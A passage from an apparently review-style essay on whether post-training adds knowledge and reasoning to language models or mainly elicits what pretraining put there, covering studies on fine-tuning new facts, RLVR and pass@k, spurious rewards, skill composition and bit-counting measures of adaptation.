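| Harm score (lower is better) | 13B | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correction recovered all of the gain from post-training on toxicity and harmful requests. On average, it recovered 58% of the gain on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives factual answers. On TruthfulQA, it recovered nearly all of the smaller model's gain and about two-thirds of the larger model's.

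Chen and colleagues think the missing part is the ability to reason and to combine information from the context. They illustrate this with a question about the cost of several dozen pastries. The base model added up the prices per dozen without multiplying by the number of dozens. The corrected model set up the calculation correctly, as $204 + $160 + $330, but gave the total as $894 instead of $694. The chat version got it right. This is a curious example, because the corrected model had recovered the reasoning and failed at the addition.

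A defender can also dispute the definition. The correction works only at the last step, so it can't recover a change that has to happen earlier in the network, even if that change adds no knowledge. The habit of checking a total before writing it down might be such a change. The 42% of the GSM8K gain that the correction didn't recover is therefore an upper limit on what was new, and the real figure could be much lower. The results of Morris and colleagues suggest this, since training 13 numbers that could alter the inner layers was enough to improve a model's mathematics.

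Chen and colleagues also tuned the same base models on LIMA's data. This made the 7B model less safe, raising its harm score from 3.84 to 4.63. Only 13 of LIMA's examples concerned safety, and the other 987 taught the model to answer whatever it was asked. This result is harder for defenders of the small-data claim to explain, since they hold that a small set can tune a model sufficiently.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, takes a position between the two camps. He compared six base models with their post-trained versions using probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's internal activations. When he asked the models whether statements containing a negation were true, probes could extract the answer almost perfectly from every model. Several base models still gave bad answers, and post-training corrected them. When he asked whether a German text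 was written by a human or an AI, the probes again did well, but post-training made the models' answers worse on average.

In both cases, the base model already contained the relevant information, and post-training changed how the model used it. This fits the knowledge claim but fits the style claim less well, because a true answer and a false one can have the same format. Laubrock also traced part of the change to early and middle layers, so it wasn't confined to the output. In one experiment, he added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data. The model became better at spotting AI authorship in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it tended to get the answer backwards on chat messages. Evidently, a model that learns to use information it already has won't necessarily apply it correctly elsewhere.

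### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues claimed that their three-example prompt, URIAL, outperforms fine-tuning and RLHF when the base model is strong. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested this on nine pairs of base and tuned models. They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10.

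On the opening question, URIAL beat the tuned version in two of the nine pairs, Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own experiments. Newer and stronger models did worse with URIAL than with tuning, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues had claimed. Llama-3-70B scored 7.71 with URIAL and 8.96 after Meta's post-training, and the base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 against 8.96 for the released model. The gap widened on follow-up questions, where GPT-4's base version fell to 5.04 and the released version scored 9.03.

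The poor follow-up scores are fairly easy to explain, since none of URIAL's examples contained a second question. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two turns each, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. LIMA showed a similar improvement when its creators added 30 dialogues. Even with the extended examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored well below the 7.73 of Meta's tuned version.

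Zhao and colleagues also found that URIAL's results depended heavily on its decoding settings, the rules for picking each token from the model's probabilities. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples at all, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on opening questions, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. This makes URIAL less impressive but supports the hypothesis, because the base model needed even less help than Lin and colleagues had thought. More random settings hurt the base model and barely affected the tuned one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reshapes a model's probabilities so that it produces good text even without carefully chosen sampling settings.

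To test whether a longer prompt could close the gap, Zhao and colleagues added more examples from a high-quality dataset, and the opening-question scores levelled off between 10 and 30 examples. They then fine-tuned the same base models on examples from that dataset. For Mistral, fine-tuning and prompting did equally well up to about 50 examples. Beyond that, the fine-tuned model's scores kept improving up to 4,000 examples, where they nearly matched those of Mistral's own tuned version. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better at first, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to catch up with the best prompt.

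This is a problem for the small-data claim, because the task was ordinary conversation, where that claim should be strongest. It is weaker evidence against the knowledge claim, because the plateau may reflect the model's difficulty using very long prompts rather than gaps in what the base model knew.

### Facts from after pretraining

Post-training must be able to add some knowledge, since a developer can train a model on a fact that nobody knew when pretraining ended. The interesting questions are how well the model learns such facts and what happens to the rest of its knowledge.

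Raghavendra and colleagues built Facts100, a set of 100 news events from after March 2023, when the pretraining data of Llama-3 8B ends. For each event, they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and one that needed a further step, such as who that artist's father is. They tested the base model and a copy already fine-tuned on multi-step questions with no recent information in them. They then supplied the events either by fine-tuning on the direct questions and their answers or by putting the relevant event in the prompt.

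| Model and source of the new facts | Direct questions correct | Two-step questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no new facts | 8 | 12 |
| Base, fine-tuned on the events | 65 | 37 |
| Base, event in the prompt | 49 | 34 |
| Reasoning-tuned, no new facts | 32 | 27 |
| Reasoning-tuned, fine-tuned on the events | 81 | 55 |
| Reasoning-tuned, event in the prompt | 86 | 71 |

The fine-tuned models were trained on the direct questions, so their high scores there mostly reflect memorisation, and the two-step questions are the real test. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that reasoning training helps a model both to learn new facts and to use them. The claim about using facts is well supported, since having the event in the prompt added 44 points for the reasoning-tuned model and 22 for the base model. The claim about learning them is not well supported, because fine-tuning on the events produced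 similar gains of 28 points for the reasoning-tuned model and 25 for the base model. The reasoning-tuned model ended higher mainly because it started higher.

Reasoning training produced that head start, raising the direct score from 8 to 32, even though it contained no news from after March 2023. The extra answers may have been good guesses, or facts that had reached the pretraining data. Either way, the reasoning training didn't supply them, so a defender of the hypothesis could count them as elicitation. A defender would also say that 100 facts are a tiny fraction of what a model learns in pretraining. Those facts contradict the stronger wording that Raghavendra and colleagues tested, "entirely", but are consistent with "almost entirely".

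The most careful study of what new facts cost is by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They began by finding out what the base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. For each question, they used 10 different prompts and collected 170 answers, consisting of the model's most probable answer to each prompt and 16 random samples per prompt. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

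- Highly known: the most probable answer was always right.
- Maybe known: it was right for some prompts and wrong for others.
- Weakly known: it was never right, but some of the random samples were.
- Unknown: all 170 answers were wrong.

Next, they fine-tuned the model on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts far more slowly than the rest. At the point where it did best on fresh questions, it had learned most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. As it went on to learn the unknown ones, it began to give wrong answers to questions it could previously answer, which is what researchers in this area mean by hallucination. A linear equation described the relationship well:

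accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about four points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Training only on unknown facts was much worse, with accuracy on highly known questions falling from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% once the model had learned the whole training set.

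Gekhman and colleagues partly agree with both sides. They think the slow learning supports the view that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining. But they also found that the choice of training facts mattered. A model trained on highly known facts answered 60.1% of the "maybe known" questions correctly, while one trained on "maybe known" facts answered 69.9%, with almost no loss on the highly known questions. Both models had seen the same format, so fine-tuning must have taught something besides format, which Gekhman and colleagues describe as better use of existing knowledge.

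They had tested only one model, and it was unclear whether the damage was unavoidable. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In their main experiment, a small Qwen model learned about 95% of 8,000 unknown facts, and its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points from its peak. In a modified procedure, they first trained the model for one pass on known facts, kept a frozen copy, and penalised the model in later training whenever its output probabilities drifted from those of the copy. The model learned the new facts almost as well, and the drop shrank to about 2 points.

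They favour interference between similar names as the explanation. When they taught a model that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, it became more likely to misplace real cities such as Milan. Training on a million invented facts about places with realistic names lowered scores by up to 39 points, while a million about places with names like "Loc_fcfb46ee" lowered them by no more than 4. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented biographies and found that the damage was worst when every example of one kind of fact, such as people's university subjects, was new to the model. Adding a few known facts near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

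These follow-ups weaken an argument defenders might have based on the 2024 result. If fine-tuning could add facts only by destroying old ones, defenders would have a principled reason to expect knowledge to come from pretraining. Pretraining's role as the source of knowledge now looks more like a consequence of how developers usually train models. But another finding by Kaplan and colleagues helps the defenders. When they updated only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, the model still learned to answer questions in the right format, with 94.6% accuracy on the known facts in its training set, but it learned only 1% of the unknown ones. Learning how to answer and learning new facts are therefore separable inside the network, much as the hypothesis implies.

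### What the critics have refuted

The small-data claim is the weakest part of the hypothesis. The curves of Raghavendra and colleagues count against it for mathematics, and the comparison by Zhao and colleagues counts against it for conversation. The worsened harm scores after training on LIMA's data also count against it. Zhou and colleagues never defined the standard for tuning a model "sufficiently", so they could still say that their 1,000 examples met it, but only if the standard was low.

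The style claim has become hard to defend outside of chat and safety. Post-training also affects whether a model does arithmetic correctly and whether it uses facts it already has, and neither is a matter of format. The best evidence is Gekhman and colleagues' comparison of "maybe known" and highly known facts, because it kept the format the same. Chen and colleagues show that a surface change accounts for only part of the gain in mathematics, though their method can't establish what the rest consists of.

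The critics' case is weakest against the claim that models learn their knowledge almost entirely in pretraining. Facts100 and the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues show that fine-tuning can add facts, so a model's knowledge need not come entirely from pretraining. But nobody in this debate has shown that ordinary post-training adds enough facts to contradict the claim.

Skills are harder to judge than facts because elicitation and teaching can raise accuracy by the same amount. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning can do either, depending on the examples. Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set on one attempt in five. If training raises that to four in five, its accuracy goes from 20% to 80%, but it can't solve any problem that it couldn't solve before. Another model might solve a fifth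 of the problems every time and the rest never, then learn to solve three-quarters of the rest. Its accuracy would also go from 20% to 80%, but most of its ability would be new.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how often the base model solved each problem before training. Gekhman and colleagues had that information. Training on "maybe known" facts gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% after training on highly known facts. Most of the difference came from questions the base model could already answer some of the time, and accuracy on unknown questions was about 1% or less in both cases. Raghavendra and colleagues did not sort their maths problems in this way, so the rise in GSM8K accuracy could be new skill, more reliable use of an old one, or a mixture. Sorting can also misclassify a problem as beyond the base model, since a model that fails 170 times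 might have succeeded on the next attempt.

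## Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability or select it?

Since 2025, the argument about skills has centred on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program scores the model's attempts at maths or coding problems, for example by comparing an answer with a known solution or running the code, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The model is not shown correct solutions, so it learns only from its own attempts. Researchers disagree about whether the model discovers new ways of reasoning, as game-playing systems have done, or only gets better at selecting from what it could already produce.

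### One attempt or 256

Researchers try to settle this by letting the model answer each problem many times. The measure they use, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem on any one attempt with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's pass@k score on a benchmark is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems. At k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. At large k, it measures the share of problems the model can solve given many tries.

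Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones, and training makes a model more reliable on the easy ones but worse on the hard ones.

| | Success per attempt, easy | Success per attempt, hard | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 2% | 31% | almost 100% |
| Tuned model | 90% | 0.1% | 54% | 69% |

The tuned model clearly outperforms the base model with one attempt per problem (k = 1) but does much worse with 256 (k = 256). A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost always solve it at least once in 256 attempts, while a model with a 0.1% chance will do so only about 23% of the time.

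Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) to versions of the same models trained by RLVR. Both versions got the same prompt, without worked examples. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds, and then scored higher on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

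A model given hundreds of attempts might reach the right number by luck, so the team read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, a school competition, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Coding results showed the same crossover, and guessing is hardly possible in coding because a program has to pass every test. But the coding comparisons started from models that had already been through post-training, so they are weaker evidence about pretraining.

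Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR finds correct answers more efficiently but stays within what the base model could already do. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked only two problems. Their comparison with distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written reasoning, is more persuasive. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k, so pass@k can detect an expansion of ability when training produces one. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, a 2026 paper on arithmetic, similarly found that RLVR changed the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of reasoning errors.

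### Gains that an average can hide

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reproduced the crossover but interpreted it differently in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem.

| Benchmark and model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
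|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base | 64.5% | 83.8% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 77.5% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| AIME 2025, base | 7.4% | 16.0% | 26.4% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8% | 19.1% | 26.3% | 36.2% | 46.7% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference at k = 256 comes down to two of them.

Their explanation is that more training can't raise pass@256 on a problem the model solves once in eight attempts, because that score is already almost exactly 100%. The training can still make the model's attempts more alike, so that it solves fewer other problems. Standard RLVR makes most of its updates on problems the model already solves this often, so pass@256 should fall whether or not the model is also learning something new. In their runs, increasing training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks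 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The average could hide gains on individual problems. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on harder benchmarks.

This is good evidence that a falling average doesn't rule out new ability. It is weaker evidence that the ability was new, since a base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will still fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. When all eight attempts fail, the update can only make those failures less probable. It contains no example of a correct solution, so any correct answers that appear afterwards must come from elsewhere in the model's repertoire, which sounds a lot like elicitation.

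Chen, Zheng and colleagues also built a method that concentrates training on the problems where pass@k has the most room to rise. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems solved. On the other three benchmarks, it gained at most 0.4 points over the base model. They tested only models of about 7 billion parameters and used one training set.

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped too early, and they left open whether much more RLVR would overtake the base model. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. Training for longer is evidently not enough by itself, given what 15 extra passes did to pass@256. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that extending a run caused a sharp drop in coding scores. Training became stable again after the researchers reset the optimizer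 and the reference policy, which is a frozen copy of the model. Training penalises the model for drifting from this copy. After a reset, the penalty measures drift from a more recent copy, so the model can gradually move further from where it began. If prolonged training does reach new abilities, this may be part of the reason.

### Combining old skills

With ordinary models, nobody outside the developer knows exactly what the pretraining data contained, so it is hard to say whether a skill is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating the pretraining data themselves. They pretrained small models (100 million parameters) on synthetic word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths,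 and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The base model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those with 15 to 20. But training on the 11-to-14 range raised pass@128 on both groups, and the largest gain in these experiments was 42 points. Training on problems that were much too hard did not produce these gains. Zhang and colleagues think this reconciles the two sides, because researchers who found no new ability had mostly tested familiar kinds of problem, where the base model had little room to improve.

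They also varied how much of pretraining was made up of a rarer kind of story, such as problems about a school when most were about a zoo. When the rarer kind made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, reinforcement learning could not get the model to apply its arithmetic to those stories. At 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations. So reinforcement learning extended the skill a long way, but only when pretraining had included enough of the rarer stories.

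Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. For example, a model might know one function that rotates the letters of a string and another that changes their case, but still need to learn to predict the result of applying both in sequence. After reinforcement learning on such combinations, the model could handle combinations it had not seen, including some with more than two functions. The ability also transferred to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced neither the generalization to new combinations nor the transfer. In their blog post, the team add that reinforcement learning on single functions improved the model's performance on those functions but did not teach it to combine them.

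In two other papers, reinforcement learning did little to teach a model to combine skills unless the model had already trained on some combinations. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar experiment with chained problems in finite-field arithmetic. When the earlier fine-tuning data included chains of two parts, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, it produced no improvement, even though the model knew all the parts. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as much training in total.

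The starting point probably explains the disagreement. A reward for correct answers can reinforce a correct chain only after the model has produced one. Yuan and colleagues report that even simple combinations were enough to train on, and a model that knows both functions may occasionally get a chain of two right by accident. It is much less likely to do so with a chain of four. This would also fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that training works best just beyond what the base model can already do.

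Evidence from less artificial tasks is mixed. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model generalised to larger sets of numbers and to forms of expression it had not trained on. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate maths skills became good at each one but struggled with problems that needed two together. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results for coding, and suggests that combining pieces of a program is easier than inventing a new step in an argument. But on problems that needed a very different approach, the last two papers both found accuracy still near zero after training.

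### Rewards that carry no information

If RLVR mostly amplifies what a model already does, it might work even when the rewards are useless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different kinds of rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, 24.1 points with rewards for incorrect answers, and 29.1 points with correct rewards.

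Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability behind those 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. By their analysis, the rule creates a bias towards whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code it cannot run, and under uninformative rewards the share of its answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

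The starting score was also easy to improve without training. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a meaningless prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. This makes the random-reward result easier to explain. It also supports the knowledge claim, because a meaningless prompt, like a random reward, adds no mathematics.

Shao and colleagues warn that the effect depends heavily on the model, and that rewards that helped Qwen often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards were effective for a Llama model on only two of the tasks tested. But in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards greatly improved OLMo 2's maths accuracy in some runs, even when the training "questions" were random tokens placed inside a maths template. One run climbed from 19.0% to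 68.5%. Without the template, scores stayed close to where they started. The results were erratic, and one run reached 86.0% before falling back to 22.5%. Among the runs trained on unrelated exam questions, the best scored 86.5% under lenient marking but zero under strict marking, because the model never put its answers in the required format.

The other objection is contamination, a possibility Morris and colleagues also raised about Qwen. Random rewards might only have helped it recall answers from its pretraining text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues this and reports that on a new, clean dataset only correct rewards led to steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to have found the layers responsible for the recall. But it treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what it needs to prove. *Exploration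 vs Exploitation* (2025) instead argues that spurious rewards can help without contamination. Its training data does not appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources.

Either way, these gains came from inside the model. But if the test problems were contaminated, training may have elicited remembered answers rather than a general skill. Contamination also complicates the wider dispute, because Yue and colleagues relied mostly on Qwen2.5 models, as did Chen, Zheng and colleagues. If Qwen has an unusual amount of latent mathematical knowledge, RLVR will look more like selection in Qwen than in other models. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models, but those models are very different from the systems people use.

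### Elicitation that is not superficial

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that post-training mostly elicits abilities the base model already has, but he rejects the word "superficial". In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), he compares a base model to a Formula 1 car at the start of a season. The team keeps the chassis and engine and spends the year improving the aerodynamics and other systems, and the best teams gain more this way than from a new chassis. He cites OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions. The gain came from changes to post-training, with most of the pretraining left unchanged.

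Lambert thinks *LIMA* got some important intuitions right for the wrong reasons. *LIMA* studied style, the main focus of academic post-training in 2023. Since then, reinforcement learning on maths problems has taught base models to write out long chains of reasoning, and their scores have risen on a wide range of reasoning tests. Lambert regards this as a change in behaviour, with style operating on top of it.

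Lambert therefore accepts most of the knowledge claim but rejects the style claim. An ability can come from pretraining even if post-training greatly changes how often the model uses it successfully.

Lambert's evidence for elicitation is less secure. He calls the success of reinforcement learning the "ultimate endorsement" of the theory, because a few thousand problems now achieve more than millions of supervised examples once did. But the model attempts each problem many times. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a model on about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each per pass and about 20 passes, so it learned from more than a million attempts. Lambert also concedes that post-training can teach new skills and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. He suggests that it is often safer to assume the model met the skill in pretraining, which is a sensible working rule but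 doesn't establish that it did.

### What a model can reach

Li and Liu try to make the distinction testable in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, even a proof of a theorem nobody has proved, so they define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget for sampling, search and training. Post-training *elicits* capability if it makes behaviours in this set more probable, and *creates* capability if it adds behaviours to the set.

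They explain why much reinforcement learning should only elicit by looking at training that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. The ideal result of such training is

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z

Here p₀(y|x) is the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, R is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.2. The odds of a correct answer then rise about 148-fold. A base model that was right 1% of the time becomes right about 60% of the time, but one that was right once in a million attempts is still right only about 0.015% of the time.

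A large jump in accuracy can come entirely from reweighting correct answers that were already in the tail of the base model's distribution, which Li and Liu call tail reweighting. Some behaviours are harder to reach because they depend on a long series of improbable steps. For these, Li and Liu argue, a reward must be combined with something that changes how the model generates its attempts, such as search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps. If the base model gives a behaviour zero probability, reweighting cannot produce it, and training has to bring in new information.

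The results of Yue and colleagues fit tail reweighting well, since the problems their trained model solved on AIME24 were nearly a subset of those the base model could solve. But the formula describes some of these experiments poorly. Yue and colleagues removed the penalty when they compared algorithms, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues set it to zero, so nothing in the objective held their models close to their starting points. The models were still limited because they had to produce a correct answer before training could reward one.

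The verdict also depends on the sampling budget, k. In the worked example with 60 easy and 40 hard problems, the tuned model seems to have lost about 31 problems at k = 256. With 4,096 attempts it would solve 99% of the benchmark, and the loss would almost disappear. Li and Liu accept that accessible support is relative to a budget, but this means that two researchers using different budgets can compare the same two models and disagree about whether training changed what they can do. Researchers therefore have to fix k in advance and justify their choice.

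A harder problem is deciding what counts as one behaviour. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time has about a 3% chance of solving a 40-step problem within 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, solving it within 256 attempts becomes almost certain. By the pass@256 test, training has created an ability, even though the model could already perform every step and training only made it more reliable.

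Zhang and colleagues' base model almost never solved problems with 15 to 20 operations, but it began to solve them after ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14. Each round of training could reinforce only what the model had just produced. But the model improved between rounds, so it may have later produced solutions that it couldn't have produced at the start. If so, many rounds that each elicit an existing ability can together create a new one, and comparing the model before and after training can't show when elicitation became creation.

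## Measuring in bits how much adaptation adds

Counting attempts tests whether a model can already reach an answer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead ask how much information must be added to the model to get the answer out. They replace the loose terms "knowledge" and "capabilities" with the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task, with and without access to the model. This puts a few training examples, a few changed parameters and a short prompt on the same scale, because each takes up some number of bits.

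### From a task to a number of bits

In their definition, a task T consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a scoring function that rates any output for any input. For school maths, the inputs are word problems, and the function gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. A program's score is its average rating on inputs drawn from the distribution.

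The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches that score:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The program has to be self-contained. To score 90% on school maths, it would have to contain everything needed to read English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long.

Now suppose the program can also read the weights θ of a language model, and that the weights don't count towards its length. The shortest program that reaches the target with this help gives the conditional complexity, C(T, δ | θ). The difference between the two is the information that the model holds about the task:

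I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

The definition adapts Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A task covers many possible inputs rather than one string, and scoring 90% on it may take far less information than scoring 100%, so the definition includes a target score.

Access to a model can't raise a task's complexity, because a program can ignore the model. Access also can't lower it by more than the number of bits needed to write down the model, give or take a small constant, because a program without access could include the weights. That number therefore also limits how much information the model can contain about the task.

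The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, on many complex tasks of practical interest, a pretrained model lets a short program get a high score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose cutoffs for "short" and "high", so they plot the best score they can find at each program length. This version of the hypothesis restates the knowledge claim, with training on a small dataset as one of several ways to write a short program. It drops the style claim, because a short program could change either the layout of a model's answers or its reasoning.

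### Why the task has to be complex

The word "complex" is easy to overlook here, but the argument depends on it. Suppose that the cipher invented last week shifts every letter seven places along the alphabet. A few examples might be enough to teach it to a language model. But a program that applies the cipher with no model at all is also short, so the model can't be holding much information about it. With some made-up numbers:

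| Task | Shortest program without the model | Shortest program with the model | Information the model holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 10 billion bits | 5,000 bits | almost 10 billion bits |
| New cipher | 1,000 bits | 500 bits | 500 bits |

A short program that uses the model is evidence of stored information only if the task would need a long program without the model. Someone who looked only at the programs that use the model would conclude that it stored more information about the cipher than about school maths.

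Raghavendra and colleagues taught Llama-3 a set of recent news events called Facts100. The answer "Miley Cyrus" is 11 characters long, or 88 bits at 8 bits per character. A plain list of 100 such answers would take roughly 10,000 bits, plus some code to match answers to questions. If an update of that size gets a model to answer the questions, this is no evidence that the model had already stored the news, because the update has room for all the answers.

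The same caution applies to low scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions such as "use only lowercase" or "do not use commas". A program can obey some of these rules without understanding the request. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted a network with random weights, it scored up to 26.6%. A pretrained model has to score considerably higher before its score is evidence of what it learned in pretraining.

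### How to count the length

Task complexity is uncomputable, which means that no general procedure can find the shortest program for every task. But any program that reaches the target gives an upper bound, since the shortest one can't be longer than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote their programs in Python and counted the bits in the script, plus any data or parameters that it has to load. They used three kinds of program:

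- **Compressed training data.** The program stores some training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. The model itself compresses the examples. If it gives a token probability q, storing that token costs −log₂ q bits, so a token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand token costs about 10. Text that the model finds predictable is almost free.
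- **Adapter weights.** The program stores a trained correction to the network, such as a LoRA adapter, at 16 bits per parameter. A million trained parameters cost 16 million bits. One variant also learns to use fewer parameters and fewer bits for each.
- **Prompts.** The program stores a compressed prompt, made up of worked examples with or without an explanation of the task, and puts it before every question.

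Neither the Python libraries nor the model's weights count toward the program's length. Switching programming languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters in theory but can matter a great deal when the whole program is a few thousand bits long. The script for running a prompt apparently takes up 3,704 bits, not counting the prompt.

The bit count also excludes the computation used to find the program. Morris and colleagues' 13 trained numbers count as only 208 bits, however much training it took to find them. This is reasonable if the question is how much information the update contains, but a short program may still take a lot of computation to find.

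### What a few thousand bits can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and the 7-billion and 32-billion versions of OLMo3. Before adaptation, these base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A 4,358-bit program raised OLMo3-32B to 72.2%, and a program of about 151 kilobytes (1.2 million bits) raised it to 78.4%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits took OLMo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference.

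Prompts mostly gave the best results among the shortest programs, compressed training data did best at medium lengths, and adapters did best among the longest. If the 4,358-bit program used a prompt, the prompt took up only about 654 bits, or 82 bytes. A method for solving school maths problems could not fit into 82 bytes, so the ability to solve them must have come almost entirely from the model.

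Much of that jump may still come from formatting, as it did in Gan and Isola's GSM8K experiment. Task complexity doesn't distinguish an answer that needed only a new format from a newly solved problem. The result strongly supports the knowledge claim, but it doesn't help decide the style claim.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses a different method and also finds that adaptation can take few bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 1,600 bits.

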